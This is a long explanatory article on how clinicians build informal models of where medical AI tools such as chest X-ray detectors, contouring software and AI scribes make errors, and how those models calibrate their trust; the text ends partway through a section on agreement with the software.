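# How clinicians learn an AI system's habits of error, and how that knowledge calibrates their trust

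## What an informal model of an AI system is

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) software to help clinicians read medical images, plan radiotherapy and notice patients whose condition is getting worse. Many of the software's mistakes recur, with the same kind of image producing the same kind of error. People who use a system every day notice this, and over months they build up their own, mostly unwritten account of how the system behaves and when its output is wrong. That account is their informal model of the system, and they use it whenever they decide whether to accept, check, change or ignore an output.

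A hypothetical radiologist is reading a chest X-ray. The detection software has marked a spot over the lower right lung as a possible nodule, a small round growth that can be an early cancer. She sees a faint round shadow there and a matching one on the left, and recognises them as the patient's nipples. She has seen the software make this mistake many times. She dismisses the mark and moves on to the rest of the film. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) lists nipple shadows and the leads of heart monitors (ECG leads) among the recurrent false positives, reported findings that are not there, that Thai radiologists described in interviews.

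She used her knowledge of when the software errs. Knowing how it works inside, for example that it is a neural network which engineers trained on a large set of labelled films, would not have helped her much with the nipple. She might know how accurate it is on average, since manufacturers commonly give figures for sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that the software flags) and specificity (the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged). From these figures she could estimate roughly what to expect from a year's films, but they are the same for every film, so they give her no reason to treat this mark differently from the next one.

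An informal model of a tool's errors can reduce the number of outputs a user has to recheck. Suppose two tools are equally accurate, each reading 900 of 1,000 films correctly. All 100 of the first tool's errors occur among the 150 films with a visible nipple shadow or ECG lead. A user who knows this can recheck those 150 films, catch every error and accept the other 850 outputs. The second tool's 100 errors follow no pattern, so its user has to recheck all 1,000 films or leave some errors uncorrected.

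### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. They define it as a function. For an input *x* and the system's output *h(x)*, the error boundary *f* returns "true" if the output is correct for that input and "false" if it is not:

*f* : (*x*, *h(x)*) → {true, false}

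The error boundary differs from the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different answers. For the chest X-ray tool, the decision boundary separates the films it marks from the films it leaves unmarked. A film with a mark on a nipple and a film with a tumour the tool missed (a false negative) are on opposite sides of the decision boundary, but they are on the same side of the error boundary because the tool is wrong about both.

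*Beyond Accuracy* uses the running example of a doctor who must decide whether to place a patient in a costly outpatient programme, with advice from software that predicts readmission to hospital. If the software were always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and right about everyone else, that rule would describe its whole error boundary, and a doctor who knew it would know exactly when to override the advice.

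The doctor's own version of the boundary is a second function, *m* : *x′* → {true, false}, which records whether she trusts the software to be right on a given input. Here *x′* stands for the features she can see, which may differ from those the software uses. She may know that a patient does not take his tablets, which the electronic record omits, and she may not have looked at the latest laboratory trends that the software has. Two patients who look alike to her can therefore differ in the software's data, and its errors among such patients will look random to her. Where *m* and *f* disagree, she either accepts a wrong output or rejects a correct one. Bansal and colleagues add that a richer model could return a probability instead of true or false, and could use the system's stated confidence. A clinician's account is probably closer to this richer kind ("usually wrong around the nipples")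 than to a strict yes-or-no rule.

Predicting what a system will do is a separate skill from spotting its errors. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research for this distinction. The radiologist has both skills. She expects the system to mark a round shadow low in the lung, and she can tell for herself that the shadow is a nipple. A student who sat beside her for six months might learn to predict the marks just as well and still not know which were wrong.

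### What clinical systems show their users

Clinical systems present their output in several forms. A detection tool usually draws a box or circle around the suspected finding. Some tools overlay a heatmap, which the reader can often switch on and off, with colour that is meant to be strongest over the regions that contributed most to the result. Many displays add a score, such as "87%" beside the word "nodule". The score applies to the finding, so a high score does not guarantee that the heatmap marks the right spot. Alerts interrupt other work, for example by warning a ward that a patient may be developing sepsis or by moving a scan with a suspected bleed to the top of the reading list. In radiotherapy, the usual output is a contour, the outline of an organ or tumour on a scan, which a clinician reviews and corrects before the team calculates the radiation dose.

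The form of the output affects what counts as an error. A mark on a nipple is simply wrong, but a contour may be off by a few millimetres along part of its edge, and somebody has to decide how far off is too far. The error boundary of a contouring system therefore depends on the tolerance people set, and two clinicians with different tolerances will disagree about where the same software fails.

### Mental models and folk theories

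An informal model is a mental model built from use. The description that fits clinicians best comes from Donald Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), which reports how people handled calculators, text editors, digital watches and other devices. Norman distinguishes the system itself from two representations of it. Designers, teachers and scientists invent a conceptual model, which is supposed to be accurate, consistent and complete. Users form a mental model as they use the system, and keep changing it until it gives workable results. Norman writes that mental models "need not be technically accurate (and usually are not), but they must be functional."

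To be functional, a mental model must let its owner predict what the system will do by running the model in her head. In an example that Popowski and colleagues take from Norman's later writing, a person can set a refrigerator without knowing the thermodynamics of refrigeration, but she needs some idea of what will happen when she turns the dial. Likewise, the radiologist should be able to guess what the software would do with a film of the same patient taken without the ECG leads.

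Norman lists six traits of mental models. They are incomplete, and people have only a limited ability to run them. They are unstable because people forget details, especially of systems they have not used for a while. They lack firm boundaries, so people confuse similar devices. They are "unscientific" in that people keep superstitious habits they know are unnecessary. They are also parsimonious, in that people will do extra physical work to save themselves mental work.

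His calculator users showed several of these traits. They cleared the machine before every problem, often pressing the CLEAR button several times. Only one of the three types of calculator needed clearing before a new problem, and it took two presses to clear fully. The habit took almost no effort, was safe on every machine, and spared people from remembering which machine they were using. A radiologist who works at two hospitals with different software might similarly carry the nipple rule from one to the other, where it may not hold. She might also recheck every mark in the lower lungs because that is easier than remembering which shadows cause trouble.

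Two more of Norman's observations apply to clinicians. People are more certain of some things they know about a device than of others, and they often doubt knowledge that is complete and correct, which makes them more cautious than they need to be. Norman also warns that a researcher's description of a user's mental model is itself only a model. Researchers need observation and experiment to find out what users believe, and what users can put into words in an interview may differ from what guides their actions.

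Mental models belong to individuals. Anthropologists call a group's shared beliefs folk theories. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, calls these theories "folk" because a social group shares them and people acquire them from everyday experience or from each other. He calls them "theories" because they contain abstractions that apply to many similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. He contrasts them with institutionalized theories, which specialists acquire from scientific literature or controlled experiments.

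Kempton's example is the household thermostat. Some people hold what he calls the feedback theory, in which the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. Heating engineers regard this theory as simplified but essentially correct. Others hold the valve theory, in which the thermostat works like a gas pedal or a tap, and a higher setting makes the furnace give out more heat per minute. A cold person who holds the valve theory turns the dial far up to warm the house faster, then turns it down again. The engineers would say the valve theory is wrong, but Kempton argues that it may still serve people well in daily use, and that both theories simplify and each causes its own mistakes.

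In a hospital, the system's documentation is the counterpart of an institutionalized theory. It gives the system's intended use, the data it was trained on, and its measured accuracy on a test set. Engineers write it from controlled tests, and it describes the system as it was at the time. A clinician's informal model comes from the patients and equipment of one department, and it can contain the nipple rule where the manual has only an overall specificity. It can also be wrong in ways that a manual is less likely to be, because a user may be right about when the software errs but mistaken about why. If the radiologist believes that the software marks anything round, her rule will work for nipples but may mislead her about other round objects.

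Researchers who study people's use of computers have since used the term "folk theory" more loosely. *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021) defines folk theories as "intuitive, informal theories that individuals develop" to explain what a technology does, and doesn't require that they be shared. Much of this research concerns social media feeds, where a wrong theory does the user little harm. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) extends the idea to semi-autonomous cars, where safety is at stake, as it is in medicine. A shared account, meaning an informal model that colleagues pass on and share, is close to a folk theory in Kempton's original sense.

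### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most research on how people go from having an account of a system's errors to acting on it takes its vocabulary from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. For example, a radiologist trusts her software if she expects it to catch a collapsed lung that she might overlook at the end of a shift. She cannot be sure that it will, and her patient could be harmed if it does not.

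Reliance is what a clinician does with the system's output, whether she accepts, checks, changes or ignores it. Lee and See describe trust as part of a sequence, taken from social psychology, that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. An informal model is among the beliefs that start this sequence. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill also affect it. A radiologist may trust the software but read without it because it takes too long to load, or distrust it but accept its output because she has forty films waiting.

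Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and in Lee and See's scheme it corresponds to the automation's true capability. Software that finds 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs is equally trustworthy for that task whether the department trusts it completely or never uses it.

Calibration is the match between trust and capability. If nine in ten of the software's marks are correct and the radiologist expects nine in ten to be correct, her trust is well calibrated. If she expects nearly all to be correct, she overtrusts the software, and if she expects only half, she distrusts it. Overtrust can lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse. Lee and See give examples of both from outside medicine. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills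 rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Trust can be calibrated on average but wrong for particular tasks, which is why Lee and See add resolution, the precision with which trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose that the software's marks are correct 98% of the time for collapsed lungs and 62% for nodules, and that it produces equal numbers of each. A user who expects 80% for both is right on average, but her trust has no resolution because she trusts the nodule marks too much and the collapsed-lung marks too little. Knowing where the errors fall would let her distinguish the two levels of reliability.

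Specificity describes what a person's trust applies to. A radiologist whose trust has high functional specificity trusts the software's fracture detection but doubts its nodule detection, while a colleague whose trust has low functional specificity holds a single opinion of "the AI". If her trust also has high temporal specificity, it follows changes in the software's capability over time and from one situation to another. For example, it drops for films from the intensive care unit, where ECG leads cross most chests, and recovers when she returns to outpatient films.

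Lee and See group the information that trust can rest on into performance (what the automation does, now and in the past), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). Knowledge of the software's internals is process information. Average accuracy and an account of errors are both performance information and differ only in their level of detail.

Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no single definition of appropriate trust. They cite an early study that defined trust calibration as the relation between the system's reliability and the user's *reliance*. The difference between trust and reliance matters when interpreting experiments. A researcher who counts how often people accept an output has measured reliance, and needs further evidence, such as a questionnaire, to draw conclusions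 about trust.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output when other available evidence conflicts with it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* treats it as a form of inappropriate reliance. A junior doctor who accepts a false mark because nothing on the film or in the record contradicts it has made a mistake, but has not shown automation bias. The radiologist would show it if she reported a nodule despite seeing the matching shadow on the other side and having last year's film, with the same two shadows, in front of her. The absence of a mark can have the same effect, as when she half notices a density behind the heart, sees that the software has flagged nothing there, and closes the film.

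## How a user learns where the system errs

A clinician learns a system's errors one case at a time. Bansal and colleagues describe a four-step cycle that repeats for every task: a case arrives, the system suggests an action, the person decides whether to follow it, and the outcome brings a reward or a penalty. Learning is a fifth step, in which the person compares the outcome with what she expected and revises her belief about where the system errs. For example, the radiologist sees that the system has marked a spot low in the right lung on a film, and she dismisses it. If a CT scan the following week shows clear lungs, she becomes a little surer of her rule about nipple shadows.

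In a hospital, the cycle can break because the outcome may arrive months later or never reach the person who made the decision. Revision can also fail. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that people filter new information through the mental model they already hold, so they may resist evidence against it. In their framework, feedback on performance teaches people when to rely on the AI and when to rely on themselves. The framework is conceptual, and the paper does not test its propositions. They found only a few studies of how a user's mental model develops through use.

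### The assembly-line game

In a study published in 2019, Bansal and colleagues watched people go through the cycle in a laboratory game. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to decide whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective. For each object, an AI adviser called Marvin recommended a label, and the worker could accept it or press a "Compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and pressing Compute neither earned nor lost anything. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random so that workers could not rely on prior expertise. Workers could earn a high score only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

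Each condition had 25 workers. To remove spam, the researchers discarded the bottom quarter by performance, which left about 19. Some of the discarded workers had probably tried to find the pattern and failed, so the published averages may overstate how well people learn.

On average, the remaining workers did learn, and over the rounds their earnings moved closer to those of a player who knew Marvin's errors perfectly. One worker, for example, learned in stages. She saw three features of each object, and Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. Early on, she accepted a recommendation for a small red circle and lost 16 cents, and after that she overrode Marvin on small red circles. She kept accepting recommendations for small blue circles and lost money on several before she began to override those too. Then she accepted a wrong recommendation for another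 small red circle. After that loss, she overrode Marvin on all small circles and played perfectly. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

The researchers inferred these stages from her clicks, which don't show whether a mistake came from a wrong belief or a lapse in concentration. She may already have known the full rule when she made the last mistake.

Her "small red circles" rule was over-fitted, in Bansal and colleagues' term, because it missed cases in which the system errs. If she had distrusted Marvin on all small shapes, her rule would have been over-generalised, covering too many cases. Under the game's payoffs, a user loses 16 cents each time an over-fitted rule leads her to accept a wrong label, and forgoes 4 cents each time an over-generalised rule leads her to reject a correct one. The over-generalised rule may also last longer. Compute pays zero whether Marvin was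 right or wrong, so she never suffers a loss that would prompt her to reconsider.

The radiologist could over-fit her rule by dismissing the false nipple marks only in men, if she first noticed them on men's films. She could also over-generalise it by dismissing every round mark in the lower lungs, and so miss a cancer. Overriding the system is riskier for her than it was for the workers, because she has no Compute button and must trust her own reading.

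### Parsimony, stochasticity and dimensionality

Bansal and colleagues varied three properties that they expected to make an error boundary easier or harder to learn. A boundary is parsimonious if a short rule describes it. "Young patients with low blood pressure" is one conjunction, meaning a set of conditions that must all hold. "Old patients with high blood pressure, or young patients with low blood pressure" is less parsimonious because it takes two. Workers scored higher when one conjunction described the AI's errors than when the description needed two. Different workers had equivalent rules built from different features, such as "red and square" or "blue and circle", so that one conspicuous feature would not determine the result.

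Adding conditions inside a single conjunction, by contrast, raised scores. The researchers attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. Fewer objects are small, red and round than are merely small, so a longer rule presumably left fewer of Marvin's errors to catch. A rule's length alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a user will do.

Dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case. Scores generally fell as the researchers added features that the workers could see, perhaps because there were more possible rules to consider. Three features with two values each, such as colour, shape and size, allow 12 rules of the form "small and round". Six such features allow 60, and the worker has to find the right one from the same small number of errors.

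Stochasticity is the extent to which errors depart from a clean rule. Bansal and colleagues varied it by setting separate error probabilities for objects that fit the rule and objects that didn't. In the clean condition, Marvin erred on every object that fit the rule and on no others. In two one-sided conditions, it erred on 85% or 70% of the objects that fit the rule and still on no others. In the two-sided condition, it erred on 85% of the objects that fit the rule and 15% of the rest. The share of workers who made the best choice rose towards 100% over the rounds when errors were one-sided, but stayed close to 50% when they were two-sided. Even with one-sided errors, more randomness made the rule harder to learn.

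The workers in the two-sided condition may have failed to learn the rule, but the payoffs allow another explanation. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting earns on average

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents,

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than 0.8. The average earnings from accepting in each condition follow from this formula:

| Error rate outside the rule, inside the rule | Accepting outside the rule | Accepting inside the rule |
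|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| 0, 0.85 | +4 cents | −13 cents |
| 0, 0.7 | +4 cents | −10 cents |
| 0.15, 0.85 | +1 cent | −13 cents |

In every row, the best policy is to accept outside the rule and press Compute inside it. But in the last row, accepting outside the rule earns only 1 cent on average, and about one acceptance in seven loses 16 cents. A cautious worker who knew the rule perfectly might have pressed Compute every time, and each press outside the rule would have counted as an error in the analysis. The weak performance may therefore reflect a weak incentive as well as failed learning.

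It is also plausible that workers failed to learn the rule. If a quarter of the objects fit the rule, about a third of Marvin's errors in that condition fall outside it and could lead workers to infer wrong rules. Paying workers to predict Marvin's errors, separately from their decisions to accept, would have distinguished the two explanations. Research on the question is still limited. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little earlier work had compared different patterns of AI errors.

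### Clinical errors with and without a pattern

Suppose one X-ray machine leaves a bright strip along the edge of its films, and the detection software marks the strip every time. A radiologist would probably learn this rule in a morning, because it has one condition, which she can see, and no exceptions. The nipple rule is harder to learn because the software does not mark every nipple, and some round shadows near a nipple are real nodules.

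Some clinical errors would look random to any user. Bansal and colleagues mention that keeping a model simple may make it less accurate on cases near its decision boundary, and that the outcome may be partly unpredictable. Whether a patient returns to hospital, for example, depends in part on what happens after discharge, and neither the doctor nor the readmission software has that information at the time of the prediction.

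Radiotherapy offers a well-described contrast between errors that form a pattern and errors that don't. *Extensive upfront validation and testing are needed prior to the clinical implementation* (Roper, Lin and Rong, 2022) is a debate between two medical physicists about how much a clinic should test contouring software before using it. Justin Roper argues for extensive testing. His institution had tried several commercial products on more than 400 test cases over two years. In one case the software labelled the lumbar spine as bladder, although the CT scan had no artefacts and covered the whole pelvis, and the patient's anatomy was unremarkable. In other cases the software outlined the spinal cord very well but missed slices near the tumour, again with nothing in the images to explain the error. A gap like that may let a dose above the cord's tolerance go undetected, and it may hardly change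 the Dice score, a common measure of how much two outlines overlap.

Mu-Han Lin, who argues the other side, replies that a few cases are enough to reveal systematic differences. Before treatment, some prostate patients receive a gel that pushes the rectum away from the prostate. Software trained on patients without the gel draws the border between the two organs badly in patients who have it, and anyone who reviews the contours can see the error. A reviewer can also see when the software starts or stops an organ's outline on a different slice from the one the clinic's protocol requires. Lin calls the subtle, unexplained errors the tail of the distribution and asks how many cases a clinic would have to sample blindly to find them.

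If a system makes a gross error in one case in 400, a user who reviews 50 cases has about a 12% chance of seeing at least one. She would need to review about 920 cases for a 90% chance. The rate of one in 400 is only an assumption, since Roper's cases were spread over several products and many parts of the body, but the rate for any one product would have to be much higher before individual users could expect to see such errors repeatedly.

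Seeing the error once would not teach her much either. The scan was unremarkable, so a single example gives her no feature to build a rule on. She could conclude that the software fails on patients of that build, on that scanner, or on bladders in general, and the case would fit all three. She can reasonably learn only that gross errors happen. A clinician can still recognise an error she could not have predicted. Lin notes that a user who scrolls through the contours would easily spot a bladder drawn on the spine.

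### Generalising from a language model's answers

Contouring software does one job, whereas a large language model, which produces text in reply to written requests, accepts any question a user can type. There is no obvious limit to the number of features of a question that might affect whether the model errs, and users have to guess how it will do from the few answers they have seen.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured what they call the human generalization function, *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), which is a person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly after she has seen its answer to question *x′*. Each survey respondent first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers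 collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and mathematics to reasoning puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, did not change whether they expected correct arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small and older language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and weighted the survey towards those. BERT predicted such changes with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A prediction based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. People evidently generalise in regular ways that depend on the questions' subjects.

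People learn more from a model's errors than from its successes. BERT estimated the average probability that a person's belief would change at 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Vafa and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to perceived difficulty. A wrong answer to an easy question about colours makes people doubt the model on a hard chemistry question, while a right answer does little to change their expectations.

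Inferring ability on one task from performance on another works well for people, since a student who cannot add is unlikely to manage calculus, but it is less reliable for language models. In one study, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position a player held in a puzzle about a soccer team, then failed an almost identically worded puzzle. Respondents who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second right. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mistake, in which people see a model compose poems and answer intricate questions and assume that it will not get simple arithmetic wrong.

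A model that answers more questions correctly can be less useful to its users. Vafa and colleagues describe two models that answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who works out the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors. A user who concludes that the second is good at mathematics gives it all three kinds of question, and if the kinds are equally common, a third of the answers are wrong. In the terms of the assembly-line game, the second user's mental model of the system is over-fitted, because it leaves out cases in which the system errs.

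To see how often this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well BERT's estimates of human beliefs matched the performance of eight models. The score for one question is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the person's belief that it will be right, and *α* is the weight on recognising wrong answers. A user with weight *α* should rely on the model only when her belief exceeds *α*/(1 + *α*). Marvin's payoffs correspond to an *α* of 4 and the same 80% threshold. When the threshold was 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. At 99% it had the worst, 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can induce false confidence when mistakes are costly.

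The differences at the high threshold are small, and they depend on BERT's estimates of what people would believe after seeing a single answer. The models are also several generations old. We can probably learn more about today's users from the asymmetry between right and wrong answers than from the ranking, though even the asymmetry's effect on behaviour is uncertain. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* reports an experiment in which 577 people could use an AI to generate diagrams, with error rates of 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used the AI less, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

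The experiment did not vary how easy the errors were to learn, and *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* recommends that later studies do so.

### AI note-writing tools

Many clinicians now use language models through AI scribes, which record the conversation with a patient and draft the visit note. A clinician who checks the draft gets quick feedback on where the scribe errs, because she was in the room and can compare the note with what she heard a few minutes earlier.

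Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at one Californian health system, 27 of whom had used the scribe in more than 50 visits. The clinicians described errors that recur under recognisable conditions. When a relative was present, the draft might attribute the relative's history to the patient, and in one case it recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. When a nurse came in to ask about chemotherapy orders for someone else, the discussion ended up in the note. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six products, also found that extra speakers and side conversations affected accuracy. The rule to check the history when someone else was in the room is short and depends on something the clinician can see, and the assembly-line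 results suggest that she should learn it quickly.

Errors with drug names seem to be more random. A cardiology clinic reports in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that its scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care". The scribe sometimes recorded medications perfectly and sometimes got them plainly wrong. A clinician who sees this can learn to check every drug name, but she can't learn which ones are safe to skip.

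Omissions are harder to notice than invented findings, which appear on the screen, because a clinician has to remember the visit to know what is missing. Clinicians may therefore underestimate how often the system omits findings, and audits offer no firm figure to correct them. *One note in three* (2026) verified 618 errors in the notes of three scribes and classed 23.1% of them as omissions, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits. The count depended heavily on the reviewers' standard. With the same evidence and the same reviewing model, changing only the instructions moved the share of suspected errors that passed review from 9.3% to 79.0%. Two clinicians who differ as much in strictness will learn different error boundaries from the same drafts.

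Most of this learning happens without much teaching. *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* (Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a health system where physicians had to watch an 11-minute video before they could use the scribe. Some paid it little attention and learned by trial and error with patients. One found that the draft ran all the patient's problems together, so the physician began to announce each topic aloud ("you're here to discuss your diabetes"), and the scribe then produced separate paragraphs. The clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed had made similar discoveries. If a patient pointed to a rash, they said "on your right arm" for the recording, and some narrated the whole physical examination.

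Besides predicting errors, these users run small experiments by changing the input and seeing whether the output improves. A radiologist can't easily do this with a film that has already been taken. Changing the input can also preserve a false belief. *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (2025) reports that many clinicians doubted that a note-writing model could handle their usual scratch notes, so they wrote much fuller ones, which often cancelled the time saved. A clinician who always supplies full notes never finds out whether short ones would be enough.

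The errors clinicians report in a scribe's drafts may also differ from those they correct. More than half of the 30 interviewees said they edited drafts to restore uncertainty, for instance where the scribe had turned "possibly" into a firm diagnosis. But in a separate analysis of 200 notes from the same health system, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that only 4.1% of 713 edited passages changed the level of certainty, while 40.0% changed tests and orders, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medication. The interviewers had shown participants examples of edits, including edits to certainty, which may have brought that kind to mind. Clinicians may also remember overconfident wording because it carries legal risk, even if it is uncommon. Some edits are additions rather than corrections, because clinicians also add details that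 nobody said aloud.

Accounts posted online have a similar limitation. Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, analysed 2,267 passages from clinicians' forums on Reddit and found reports of misattributed, invented and missing content. Their search terms included "wrong" and "hallucination", so the passages show which errors people discuss but not how often those errors occur.

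Some physicians stop using a scribe before they have had long to learn its errors. Ketchersid and colleagues interviewed one who gave the scribe back because it slowed the work down. Another, who had seen it make mistakes, thought it might be worth trying again in a couple of years. Until then, that physician will know its errors only from the first few notes.

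## What everyday clinical work shows and hides

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed 11 Thai radiologists who had used AI for chest X-rays every day for four years and read about 31 films a day on average. They also interviewed 10 AI experts, most of them university staff who work on medical imaging systems.

The radiologists said they had learned the software's habits by using it. "We've learned what it often gets wrong and check those again," said one with eight years in the profession. Another described rechecking the error-prone findings more carefully and sometimes looking for additional details. Besides nipple shadows and ECG leads, the recurrent false positives included bone artefacts, and the radiologists also expected false marks on calcifications, blood vessels and external devices. One warned that software without the patient's history can misleadingly label a finding as tuberculosis,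 because diagnosing the disease usually requires that history.

The radiologists probably had some of this knowledge before they used the software. One with five years' experience said that his training already let him guess where false positives were likely. A shadow that misleads a first-year trainee may well cause a false positive in a detection tool too, so a radiologist can have a reasonable idea of the tool's errors before seeing any. The interviews don't separate what the radiologists already knew from what they learned over four years of seeing the software's marks.

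Several radiologists described the same routine. They look at the original film, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the software's output, and then go back to the film to compare the two. If the software has flagged the area that already worried them, they are done. If it has flagged something else, they look at that spot again. The order matters for learning because a radiologist who has already formed a diagnosis can tell when the software disagrees with it. If she had seen the marks first, she could not be sure what she would have found alone.

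Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed radiologists for 20 to 30 minutes each. They did not watch anyone read or test whether the accounts were correct, for example by comparing a radiologist's list of findings the software handles poorly with a count of its errors. They also did not show the radiologists a shared example, so each described the system at her own hospital. Because they recruited only radiologists who had used the software for at least three years, they would not have heard from anyone who stopped using it sooner.

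All the recurrent errors that the radiologists listed were false positives. Their software may produce more false positives than misses, but clinicians whose tool missed a great deal might well list the same errors, because they find out about the two kinds of error in different ways.

### Errors that leave no trace

A false positive is on the screen for the radiologist to judge, but a miss, like a scribe's omission, leaves nothing there to check. She notices it if she finds the lesion herself. Otherwise she depends on somebody else finding it, perhaps a colleague who reads the next scan or a doctor who sees the patient when the symptoms get worse. Until then, she has only her own reading to judge the software by, and she will draw the wrong conclusion whenever that reading is wrong:

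| On the film | Software | Her reading | Her conclusion about the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesion | Mark | Normal | False positive (correct) |
| Lesion | Mark | Normal | False positive (wrong) |
| Lesion | No mark | Lesion | Miss (correct) |
| Lesion | No mark | Normal | Rightly left unmarked (wrong) |

Both wrong conclusions occur in practice. A health system in Pennsylvania used software to flag suspected bleeds on outpatient head scans and move those scans up the reading list. A blinded second reader reviewed 34 scans that had counted as false positives and found four probable bleeds that the original radiologists had missed. Those four alerts would have looked like software mistakes to the original radiologists.

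The error in the table's last row is harder to discover because the radiologist and the software agree. *Incidental pulmonary embolism in patients with cancer* reports a retrospective review of CT scans for blood clots in the lung arteries that the original readers had not been looking for. The reviewers found clots missing from the original reports, including some that the AI algorithm had also missed. In daily work, the radiologist and the software would have seemed to agree correctly on the scans where both missed a clot.

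Formal audits can share this blind spot. *Diagnostic accuracy of decision support software* (2023) describes a check of a tool that looks for blocked large arteries in the brain. Researchers at a British district general hospital compared the tool's output with the radiologists' reports on 300 scans, and a specialist reviewed the scans on which the two disagreed. The tool found 18 of 21 blockages, or 86%. A blockage that both the tool and the radiologist missed would not be among the 21, so the true detection rate may be lower.

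Suppose a radiologist misreads 40 of every 1,000 films, the software misreads 100, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong on 4 films, the software alone on 96, and the radiologist alone on 36. If she treats her own reading as the truth, she will count 132 software errors, 36 of which are really hers, and miss the 4 they share. She will think the software's error rate is 13.2% when it is 10%. If the same films are hard for both of them, as seems likely, the software will be right on fewer of the films she misreads, and she will miss more of its errors.

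*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes an experiment in which researchers slipped test cases into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening practice. Even with these additions, only about 1% of cases were cancers. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers there than in a laboratory session where cancers were common. If the same is true of chest films, a radiologist is more likely to miss a rare disease than a common one, and so less likely to notice when the software has missed it too.

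### Selective feedback

A clinician could correct her account if she learned every patient's final diagnosis. In practice, whether she learns it depends partly on what she decides. The radiologists interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* said they could get feedback when they asked for more imaging or when a suspicious lesion went to biopsy. The pathologist then gave them the diagnosis. A mammogram that a radiologist passes as normal leads to no biopsy, so she can learn of a missed cancer only if the later records are available and she goes back to them.

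The radiologist with the nipple rule has the same problem. When she takes a mark seriously, she may order a CT scan and find out within days whether she was right, but she gets no follow-up on the marks she dismisses. Suppose she dismisses 40 marks a month as nipples, and one in a hundred of them is a real nodule. She will wrongly dismiss about five nodules a year, and the rule will still feel reliable because she has stopped investigating the only cases that could count against it.

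Some nodules will show up on later films. By then the nodules may have grown, a colleague may be reading the films, and neither radiologist may remember the mark from a year earlier. Radiologists who read for hospitals they never visit presumably hear even less about how their patients fared.

### When the software agrees and when it disagrees

Clinicians seldom learn the final diagnosis, so their most regular evidence about the software is whether it agrees with them. In 2017, fourteen radiologists at a German university hospital described how they used this evidence. Their department had worked for almost two years with software that scores stroke damage on CT scans of the brain. They usually made the urgent first assessment without it and used it later, when writing the detailed report.

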